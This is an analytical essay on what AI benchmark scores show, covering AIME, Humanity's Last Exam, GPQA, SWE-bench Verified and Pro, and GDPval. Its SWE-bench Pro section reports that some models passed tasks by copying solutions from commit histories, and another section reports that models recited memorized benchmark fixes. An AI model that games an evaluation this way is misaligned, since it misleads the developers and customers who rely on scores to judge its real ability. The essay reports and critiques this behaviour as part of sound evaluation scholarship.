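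AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, helps select high school students for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Students have three hours for fifteen problems and get credit only for the final answer, a whole number from 0 to 999. OpenAI accurately described it as an exam for the country's brightest high school mathematicians. Artificial Analysis describes the 2025 papers as testing "olympiad-level mathematical reasoning", although AIME is only the qualifier, and the olympiad itself requires written proofs, which graders read.

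OpenAI opens its o1 announcement by ranking the model among the top 500 students in the US on the AIME, a math exam. That rank is based on a score of 13.9 out of 15. To get it, OpenAI had o1 attempt each problem 1,000 times and used a trained scoring function to choose among the attempts. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 11.1. OpenAI gives all of these numbers further down, but someone who reads only the first sentence will probably assume o1 took the exam as a student would.

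### Humanity's Last Exam

By the end of 2024, the best models were scoring about 90% on MMLU. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI responded in January 2025 with a much harder test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of an inscription on a Roman tombstone.

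Contributors had to try their questions on several leading models and could submit only those the models failed. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 such questions, which human reviewers then narrowed down. Early scores were therefore low partly because of this filtering, as the organizers acknowledge.

They also warned that a high score, while demonstrating expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers, "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". The warning appears in both the preprint and the journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium. The journal version is otherwise more modest. In the preprint, they described the exam as "designed to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark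 of its kind", but in *Nature* a year later they called it "an expert-level" benchmark and used the initials HLE in place of its full name.

xAI quoted the description from the preprint. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it called it the most intelligent model in the world, and announced that a version called Grok 4 Heavy was the first to score 50% on the exam. That score was for the text-only questions, with several copies of the model working in parallel and using tools. Grok 4 alone, without tools, scored about 25% on the full exam. Elon Musk said at the launch that, on academic questions, Grok 4 was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". Humanity's Last Exam can't show this, because its authors published no human score to compare with.

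Some of the people who worked on the exam have also described it broadly. Tung Nguyen, a contributor, told his university's news service that it was one of the clearest assessments of the gap between AI and "human intelligence" (Texas A&M, 2026). The paper claims to measure a gap only on closed-ended academic questions.

FutureHouse published its audit of the exam in the month Grok 4 came out. It checked 321 questions using its own literature-search program and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that, of the answers checked, the literature contradicted 29% (plus or minus 3.7 points) and supported about half, while about a fifth depended on interpretation.

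*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post about the audit, reproduces several examples. One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the listed answer is oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson, and theory predicts it would be a solid. FutureHouse also objected that the question was trivia, not PhD-level research.

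FutureHouse blamed the way the organizers had collected the questions. Reviewers did not have to check a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes, and the rule that models must fail each question probably raised the share with wrong answers. Suppose that each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question and that writers had the wrong answer to 5% of them, or 3,500. Nearly all of these would meet the rule, because a model that answered correctly would disagree with the writer and be marked wrong. Of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, about 27% would then be faulty.

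In response, Phan and colleagues ran their own check and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and with 15.4% across the exam. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. So the two groups differ mainly about how much expert disagreement makes an answer wrong. Both had a stake in the result, since FutureHouse had been testing its own research software on these questions and Phan's team was defending its benchmark.

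### What "PhD-level" can mean

Most of the non-experts who scored 34% on GPQA had doctorates or were working towards them, but in different fields from the questions they were answering. A physicist with a PhD would probably do badly on the chemistry questions, even with a web browser and half an hour for each. The experts' 65% is an average of people answering questions in their own fields. Hardly anyone could score that high on the whole test, so "PhD-level" understated the breadth of o1's knowledge.

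The label "PhD-level" was also too generous because universities award PhDs for original research, which these exams deliberately exclude. GPQA requires questions with known answers, and the rules of Humanity's Last Exam forbid open-ended questions. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking, and they often work for months without knowing whether an answer exists.

Willison (2024) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who tried o1 when it came out and found that it could reach a correct solution with many hints but did not produce the key ideas itself. He compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and thought this an improvement on earlier models. Andrew White, a chemist at FutureHouse, was more impressed. He said that observers had been disappointed by chatbots' lack of progress in supporting scientific work since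 GPT-4, and that o1 had changed that. These are only two people's impressions, but neither man described o1 as a colleague with a PhD, as the GPQA result might lead one to expect.

Tao's comparison is now out of date. Results like Claude Fable 5.2's in black hole physics are direct evidence that a model can do research. An exam score was never a good substitute for that evidence, even if models that do well on exams later turn out to be good at research.

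Matching a person's score also means less when the conditions differ. A person taking an exam has no equivalent of Google's 32 answers per question or OpenAI's 1,000 attempts per problem. These methods can still be legitimate, since a customer may not care how many attempts a computer needs if the final answer is right and the price is acceptable. But that customer can infer little from the human score about how the model would do with one attempt. Comparing models with professionals on samples of their actual work avoids some of these problems but has others.

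### How general is the knowledge?

Baack and colleagues looked more closely at five popular benchmarks that they class as tests of general knowledge. At least one of the five appeared in 74.5% of the announcements they surveyed. They argue that these benchmarks are presented as measuring knowledge or reasoning in general but focus heavily on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), especially mathematics. Their breakdown of the questions only partly supports this argument. The table adds up the STEM subjects for each benchmark, excluding medicine where it is listed separately.

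| Benchmark | STEM share | Largest other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 100% | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 82%, including medicine | Humanities and social science, 9% |
| MMMU | 49% | Medicine, 17%; business, 14% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | Law, 9% |
| MMLU | 33% | Humanities, 23%; social sciences, 21% |

The claim is right about GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, the two benchmarks closest to the "PhD-level" claims. It is debatable for MMMU and MMLU-Pro, where about half of the questions are on STEM subjects, and wrong for MMLU, where two thirds are on other subjects. Humanity's Last Exam does emphasize mathematics, which makes up 41% of its questions, but GPQA Diamond has no mathematics category. Across all the questions that Baack and colleagues counted, mathematics makes up about a third of the science category and only about a tenth of the total.

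The hardest tests are the narrowest, perhaps because of how they are graded. Automatic grading requires one short answer that specialists accept. Mathematicians can write very difficult questions with such answers, but most difficult questions in history or literature require an argument. A model's score on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore little evidence of whether it matches an expert historian, although the exam's name suggests broad coverage.

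Baack and colleagues also think some benchmark authors encouraged broad claims because they wanted to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). MMMU and MMLU-Pro both refer to a scheme by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind that divides the path to AGI into levels. At the "Expert AGI" level, a system performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The scheme doesn't specify who counts as a skilled adult or how many tasks are enough.

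Baack and colleagues argue that, because of this ambition, the benchmarks emphasize reasoning and a broad range of subjects but neglect construct validity. MMLU-Pro, for example, has up to ten answer options per question where MMLU has four, and more problems that are supposed to need "deliberate reasoning". The paper never defines the term. Its analysis of GPT-4o's mistakes suggests that the term means drawing logical conclusions from facts the model has already recalled, but a correct answer alone can't establish that a model did this.

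This explanation is convincing for MMMU and MMLU-Pro, which state the aim explicitly. It is weaker for the other tests. GPQA expresses concern about AI systems that know more than people, but one can want to supervise such systems without believing that a quiz measures progress towards them. Humanity's Last Exam warns that a high score would not alone suggest AGI, and Baack and colleagues count even this warning as a sign that ideas about AGI shaped the exam. If both claiming and disclaiming a link to AGI count as evidence, it's hard to see what a paper could say to avoid that conclusion. The exam's name and the word "final" are better evidence, and xAI repeated that word.

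The scheme can't explain the earlier expert comparisons, though. Google took its figure from the MMLU paper, published in 2020, three years before the scheme, and OpenAI paid for its own human baseline on GPQA. Human scores probably did more than any theory of AGI to make exam results sound like expertise, because they let developers explain an unfamiliar test in half a sentence.

### The scores in late 2026

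On GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions, or about 16, may be invalid. If so, GPT-6 Astra gave the official answer to at least nine invalid questions. It may have worked out what the question writers intended or seen the answers in training, or the estimate may be too high.

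AIME 2025 has joined MMLU among the saturated benchmarks. OpenAI reported 100% on it for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam took longer to rise. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0% in the organizers' tests, and GPT-5 later reached 25.3%. By early 2026 the best scores were between about 40% and 50%, according to Lab Manager's *New AI benchmark highlights limits of machine intelligence*. Artificial Analysis now also lists HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning. The original exam needed revision before scores went much higher. If 18% of its biology, chemistry and health answers are wrong, an expert who got every question right would score only 82% on that part, and a model could beat the expert only by giving wrong answers that match the key.

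## Does a high score on a bug-fixing test show that a model can do software engineering?

The tasks in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, come from real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so they are much closer to software engineering than exam questions are to a scientist's work. AI developers cite SWE-bench scores when they claim that their models are good at software engineering, but that job also includes deciding what to build, designing it and keeping it running.

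### From a bug report to a score

Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench in 2023 from 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Programmers on these projects work on GitHub, a site for storing and changing code. Someone who finds a fault describes it in an "issue". Someone else writes a change to the code, called a patch, and submits it with new tests. If the project's maintainers approve the patch, they merge it into the main code.

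Jimenez and colleagues built each task from a resolved issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The model receives that code and the text of the issue, and has to find the right files and edit them. The harness then runs tests that the model never sees. Some check the fault, so they fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Others passed before the human fix and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets the point only if all the tests pass.

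The original programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can be unfair to anyone who fixes the fault differently. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn. A user noticed that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test requires the function to give a warning with exact wording that the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the model can't read.

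OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to remove such tasks. It had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and dropped any task in which even one reviewer found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% and left about 540. From these, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a programmer over an hour, then chose others at random to reach 500. It published the resulting set, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. The new set has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so much of the increase probably came from removing tasks that no one could have solved.

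### What people called it

The benchmark's creators chose some of the broad language. The "SWE" in its name stands for software engineering, and the original paper's title asks whether language models can resolve "real-world GitHub issues". OpenAI described its version as a test of solving "real-world software issues". Both phrases are accurate, since the issues are real, but the word "issues" limits the claim, and announcements often leave it out.

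OpenAI also meant SWE-bench Verified to help it track dangerous abilities. Its policy for doing so, the Preparedness Framework, counted autonomous software engineering towards a "Medium" level of risk. OpenAI worried that the original benchmark underestimated models' abilities, and so could lead it to underestimate the risk. It cautioned that the tasks covered only a narrow part of that risk. Developers have since used the same score to promote their models in release announcements.

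Alibaba's Qwen team announced Qwen3-Coder in 2025 with results on eight benchmarks, which it summed up as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks". Five of the eight involved SWE-bench-style issue fixing, according to *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026). That December, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex with a record score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025) described the model as "designed to automate complex software engineering tasks". In June 2026, Anthropic credited Claude Fable 5 with "exceptional performance in software engineering", and its results also included SWE-bench Pro. None of these claims depended on a single benchmark, although most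 of Alibaba's benchmarks tested the same type of task.

### Small repairs in well-known code

Epoch AI examined the 500 tasks in June 2025. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that about 90% are fixes an experienced engineer could make in under an hour. The table uses the time estimates that OpenAI's reviewers gave for an engineer who knew the code.

| Estimated time to fix | Share of tasks | Average lines changed in the human fix |
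| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | Under 1% (three tasks) | Not given |

The estimates may be too low. When engineers attempted four of the tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But four tasks are too few to correct the estimates in the table, and we don't know how well those engineers knew the projects.

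Bug fixes make up 87% of the benchmark, new features 9% and reorganizing existing code 4%. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and five projects account for more than 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. A programmer at a bank or a hospital mostly works on private code that no model has seen, often from incomplete requests. OpenAI's reviewers removed unclear issues because nobody can grade answers to them fairly. This made the score more reliable but the tasks less like a programmer's daily work.

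Other researchers have complained that some tasks are too easy because the issue contains a suggested fix. Brand and Denain disagree, because people who report bugs often suggest fixes and many projects ask them to. They are right that a suggested fix doesn't make the task unrealistic, but passing such a task is weaker evidence that the model could have found the cause alone.

They conclude that solving nearly everything in the benchmark would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects by itself. This ability is valuable, and the label "fixes bugs in Python projects" is short enough to fit in any announcement's table.

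### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

A project's maintainers look for more in a patch than whether it passes the tests. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reported how four maintainers had judged patches written by models. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the 500 tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the hidden tests. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

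METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with acceptable patches for 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the automated test scores. From METR's counts, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, so their adjusted acceptance rate was about 32%. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, so the maintainers would have merged patches for only about 21% of the tasks.

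The 68% figure is based on 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error bars don't include. If the true figure were 55%, the models' adjusted average would be about 38% instead of about 32%, still far below 56%. The gap appeared in all three projects.

Some rejections were for style or for code that did not follow the project's standards. Others were for more serious problems, in which the patch passed every test but broke something else or did not fix the fault.

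METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and METR expects that better prompting would have solved many of the quality problems. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the models. All five models are now old, so the 24 points are a poor guide to what a maintainer would think of a model released this autumn. They do show that in 2025 someone who took "solves 60% of issues" to mean they would no longer have to deal with 60% of their issues would have been badly wrong. In early 2025, METR had found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when the best models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks the maintainers' verdicts make that result slightly less surprising.

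### Tests that reject correct answers

By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

It took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks to have faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible:

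- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. A patch for the code checker pylint, for example, had to contain a function called "get_annotation", a name that the issue never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue had not asked for. One human patch in the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues at once. The model received the text of one of them but had to pass the tests for all three.
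- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% is the faulty share of the 138 tasks OpenAI picked, not of the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked those tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so one would expect more of them to be faulty. The faulty tasks number 82, or about 16% of the full 500. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%, and the best model, at 80.9%, would have had about 14 tasks left to gain.

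OpenAI's count is higher than Epoch AI's. Brand and Denain had looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading entries had solved, found 14 of them invalid, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty. They expected 10% to be an upper limit because they said they had been deliberately strict. OpenAI had six or more engineers review each task, so it may have found faults that two researchers missed. METR's study offers a little evidence against the higher count. Its maintainers also looked at failed patches for 27 tasks, and they thought the tests had rejected a valid solution in only one. But 27 is a small number, and many of those patches may have failed because they were wrong.

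OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Faults in those tasks would probably be of the opposite kind, with tests so lax that a bad patch passes. METR's maintainers rejected some patches like this, so a model's true ability could be higher or lower than its score.

### Remembering the fix

The 84% ceiling is based on the assumption that no model can solve an impossible task, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the hidden tests require a new setting called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't clearly specify. The issue and the old code alone would give a model no reason to choose that name. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes a statement that a setting with this name had appeared in Django around version 4.1, followed by a decision to add it.

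A person could guess a name like this once or twice, and some names are easier to guess than others, but doing so on 31 tasks is much harder to explain without some knowledge of what the programmers later did. A human expert on Django might also remember its release notes, but an engineer who received the issue at the time could not have known the name, because no one had yet written the notes for that version.

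OpenAI then tested how much of the benchmark GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. It used GPT-5 to prompt each model about every task, in conversations of up to 15 turns, and checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answers. All three models reproduced parts of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix when given little more than the task's identification number.

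This shows that all three models were contaminated, but not how much the contamination raised their scores. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks. Its interrogator was also trying to draw out memorized fixes, and a model might recite a fix under that questioning but fail to recall it under ordinary conditions. OpenAI says it found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen. It also makes the stronger claim that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect real improvements in software development, but they may reflect both memorization and real improvement. Still, the gain from 74.9% to 80.9% is only 30 tasks, so a few dozen remembered fixes would be enough to produce it.

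Contamination changes what a score means even when the benchmark stays the same. In 2023, a pass was fairly good evidence that a model had worked out the fix. By 2026, the model could instead have seen the fix in training, and the total score counts both kinds of pass. The difference matters a lot to a customer, because remembering Django's history won't help a model fix the customer's own billing system. METR's method can't separate the two either, since a maintainer would presumably accept a patch that the model remembered from the project itself.

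When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

### A good test while models were bad at it

OpenAI still maintains that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress after its release, and the scores support this. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in August 2024, and a year later the best model solved 74.9%, or about 208 more tasks. Even if the later model had solved all 82 faulty tasks from memory, it would still have solved 126 more sound tasks than GPT-4o. Memory may have helped with the sound tasks too, but it is unlikely to account for the whole improvement.

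The faults mattered much less while scores were low. Every model fails a broken task, so broken tasks lower all the scores without changing the ranking. Once the leading models have solved nearly all the sound tasks, only the broken ones can separate them, and the model that has memorized the most from GitHub ranks first. METR's maintainers, who didn't rely on test scores, also judged newer models more favorably, although their verdicts may have improved more slowly than the scores did.

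So a 40-point gain was fair evidence that a model was better at fixing bugs than last year's model. The February audit undermines the narrower claim that a model is "the best" because it leads by one point.

### The meaning gap

In August 2026, Shibaev and colleagues, most of them at the software company JetBrains, tested whether a model that gets better at fixing issues also gets better at other programming. If it does, calling a bug-fixing score "coding ability" does less harm. The researchers use the term "meaning gap" for the mismatch between what a coding benchmark measures and the general coding ability people infer from it.

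They took seven models that other groups had trained further on records of AI agents resolving issues, a common way to raise a SWE-bench score, and compared each with the model it started from on three new tests. All three use code from Django, which supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, so general improvement should be most likely to show up there. In the first test, the model writes a missing piece of a program from a description. In the second, it completes a half-written piece. In the third, it gets a file with one corrupted piece and the resulting error report, and has to find and repair the damage. They also compared the models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems.

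The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points.

| Model after extra training | SWE-bench Verified | Writing | Completing | Repairing | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
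| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |

Every model improved a lot on SWE-bench, but of the 28 results on the other tests, 18 got worse and 10 got better. The most surprising result is in the repair column, where six of the seven models became worse at fixing faults in Django after being trained to fix faults. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since each model attempted each task only once. SWE-agent-LM-7B's scores collapsed partly because it failed to follow instructions, a problem that sometimes affected OpenHands LM 32B too. Writing improved slightly in six of the seven models, so the results are not quite as uniform as the paper's description, "no cross-task transfer".

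One reasonable objection to the design is that these models had learned to work step by step with tools for searching and editing files, but Shibaev and colleagues mostly tested them without any. A model may do worse without its usual tools and still have become better at software engineering. The paper includes one comparison with such tools, which the team says doesn't settle the matter.

The results also come from small open models with narrow extra training, so they don't show that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 owes its scores to the same effect. Shibaev and colleagues say that leading models usually improve across many kinds of benchmark at once, which is better evidence of general progress, and that people now use such models widely for real programming. The study does show that a model can gain 30 points on SWE-bench without improving generally. A developer that relies mostly on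 issue-fixing tests therefore needs more evidence before it makes claims about "coding" as a whole.

### The replacement lasted five months

In February, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which works in much the same way but has longer tasks, draws on private as well as public projects, and isn't limited to Python. It was clearly harder. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a single announcement gave GPT-5.2's scores as 80% on SWE-bench Verified and 55.6% on SWE-bench Pro. When OpenAI probed models for memorized tasks, it also found some from SWE-bench Pro, but fewer than from SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

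The best score on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates the retraction to July 8.

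The best score is hard to reconcile with that estimate. If models could solve none of the broken tasks, the highest possible score would be about 70%, ten points below what Claude Fable 5 had already reached. This is partly because some tasks, 9.4% of the benchmark by the engineers' count, are broken in the model's favour, with tests that check too little. Counting those as solvable raises the ceiling to about 75%, so Fable 5 must still have passed at least 35 or so tasks that the engineers considered unfair. It may have guessed what the tests checked for or memorised the fixes, or the engineers may have been too strict. Models can also pass by copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit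 histories, the logs of past changes to the code.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in both decisions. In February, it moved from a benchmark on which GPT-5.2 had been slightly below the best score to one on which it had claimed the record. It withdrew its support from the second benchmark a month after Anthropic announced a score of 80.3% for Fable 5, which The Decoder compared with GPT-5.5's 58.6%. But OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified, so it was criticizing its own work, and anyone can compare the public issues with their tests. Whatever prompted the audits, their findings look sound to me within their limited scope.

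### What the announcements report now

In September 2026, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Its table of coding results for Astra does not include SWE-bench. Astra leads in three of the six rows: Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE, and OpenAI's own test of database migrations. Claude Fable 5 is slightly ahead on both versions of FrontierCode, and Claude Opus 5 leads on a combined index from Artificial Analysis. Most of these margins are tiny, so the table supports a weaker claim, that Astra is about as good as the best models.

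Anthropic has made equally broad claims. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) calls them "the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work". *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the model "excels on valuable software engineering tasks" and cites two benchmarks, Frontier-Bench and CursorBench. One Frontier-Bench task described in the announcement is to rebuild a machine part as a 3D model from a drawing. This requires writing code, but many people would call it mechanical design.

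Newer benchmarks address some of the old complaints. FrontierCode tests whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real project, which is the standard METR's maintainers applied. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode with an extra instruction asking for "clean, mergeable code", similar to the prompting METR had expected to help. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, ahead of Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. It also led on another coding benchmark, FrontierSWE, with 69.9%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) includes the description "sets a new bar in coding", yet Franzen notes that Anthropic recommends a cheaper model, Opus 5.5, for most coding work.

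Some of the best evidence that a model can do software engineering comes from outside the benchmarks. In June, Anthropic reported that the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to complete a migration across 50 million lines of code in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic chose the example and didn't say how much checking Stripe's engineers did afterwards. But a migration of that size is clearly software engineering, and it is far larger than any task in SWE-bench Verified.

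## Do tests of office work and computer use show that a model can do a job?

Stripe's migration was a real job, but nobody can repeat it with every new model to compare them. Two benchmarks are attempts to turn real work into a repeatable test. In GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, models have to produce things that professionals produce, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. In OSWorld, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong and elsewhere introduced in 2024, models have to complete tasks on a desktop computer. OpenAI has cited both as evidence that its models match or surpass people.

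### How OpenAI chose the work

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says the purpose of GDPval is to track how well models perform on "economically valuable, real-world tasks". OpenAI thought exams and coding contests had helped improve models' reasoning but were too unlike most people's everyday work.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is named after gross domestic product (GDP), and its choice of occupations starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it takes the five occupations with the highest total wages among those that consist mainly of computer work. GPT-4o labeled each task that the Labor Department lists for an occupation as digital or not. The occupation counted as computer work if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, with more weight given to important and frequent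 tasks.

This produced 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The list includes lawyers, accountants and software developers, but also registered nurses, concierges and police supervisors. Up to 40% of the work in such an occupation can be physical, and GDPval doesn't test that part, so its nursing tasks can include writing a care plan but not changing a dressing.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product the professional made. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI's first published scores come from a public subset of 220, five per occupation.

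### Wins, ties and losses

OpenAI scores a model by showing the model's work and the professional's to someone in the same occupation, without saying which is which. The grader takes over an hour on average to decide which is better or call it a tie. In the first round, each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt.

The graders could sometimes have guessed where a piece of work came from. Patwardhan and colleagues mention that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so their judgments of which work was better partly reflect personal taste.

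The headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Suppose it wins 8 of 20 comparisons, ties 6 and loses 6. Its score is (8 + 6) / 20, or 70%. Counting only wins makes it 8 / 20, or 40%, and leaving the ties out of the total as well makes it 8 / 14, or 57%. The professionals win 6 and tie 6, so they match or beat the model 60% of the time. Both the 70% and the 60% are accurate, because each includes the 6 ties.

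The appendix to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports the actual results in three ways. In the table below, the row for ties is the first row minus the second.

| GDPval result | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| "No ties" | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

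OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the "no ties" figures, but counting each tie as half a win gives almost the same numbers.

The announcement's main table includes only the first row, which counts wins and ties together. In that row, GPT-5.2 Thinking is 32 points ahead of GPT-5, but more than half of the gain comes from ties, and clear wins rose by only 14 points. The improvement is still real, because a tie is better than a loss. The first row also makes the Pro version look barely better than Thinking, although Pro's rate of clear wins was ten points higher.

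A model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%, because the headline score counts ties as well as wins. If a share t of comparisons are ties, two equally good sides would each win (1 − t) / 2 of all comparisons and score (1 + t) / 2. With 21.1% ties, that is about 61%. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored well above this, so OpenAI had good grounds for claiming that it did better than professionals on these tasks.

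### From a task to an occupation

OpenAI carefully limited one claim to tasks, writing that GPT-5.2 "outperforms industry professionals at well-specified knowledge work tasks spanning 44 occupations". Further down, it called GPT-5.2 Thinking its first model that "performs at or above a human expert level" and its best yet for "real-world, professional use". Someone who remembers only these later phrases may think the model can do a whole job.

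Patwardhan and colleagues list several reasons not to conclude from a model's GDPval score that it can do a job. Each request comes with full instructions, and the model gets one try, so it can't ask the client questions or revise a draft. The test leaves out work that depends on unwritten know-how, private personal data, specialized company software or talking to other people. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. OpenAI also acknowledges in its introduction to GDPval that a job usually involves more than the tasks someone could put in writing.

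Results also varied widely among the 44 occupations, which the average doesn't show. In some occupations every model did badly, but five tasks per occupation are too few to establish much about any one occupation.

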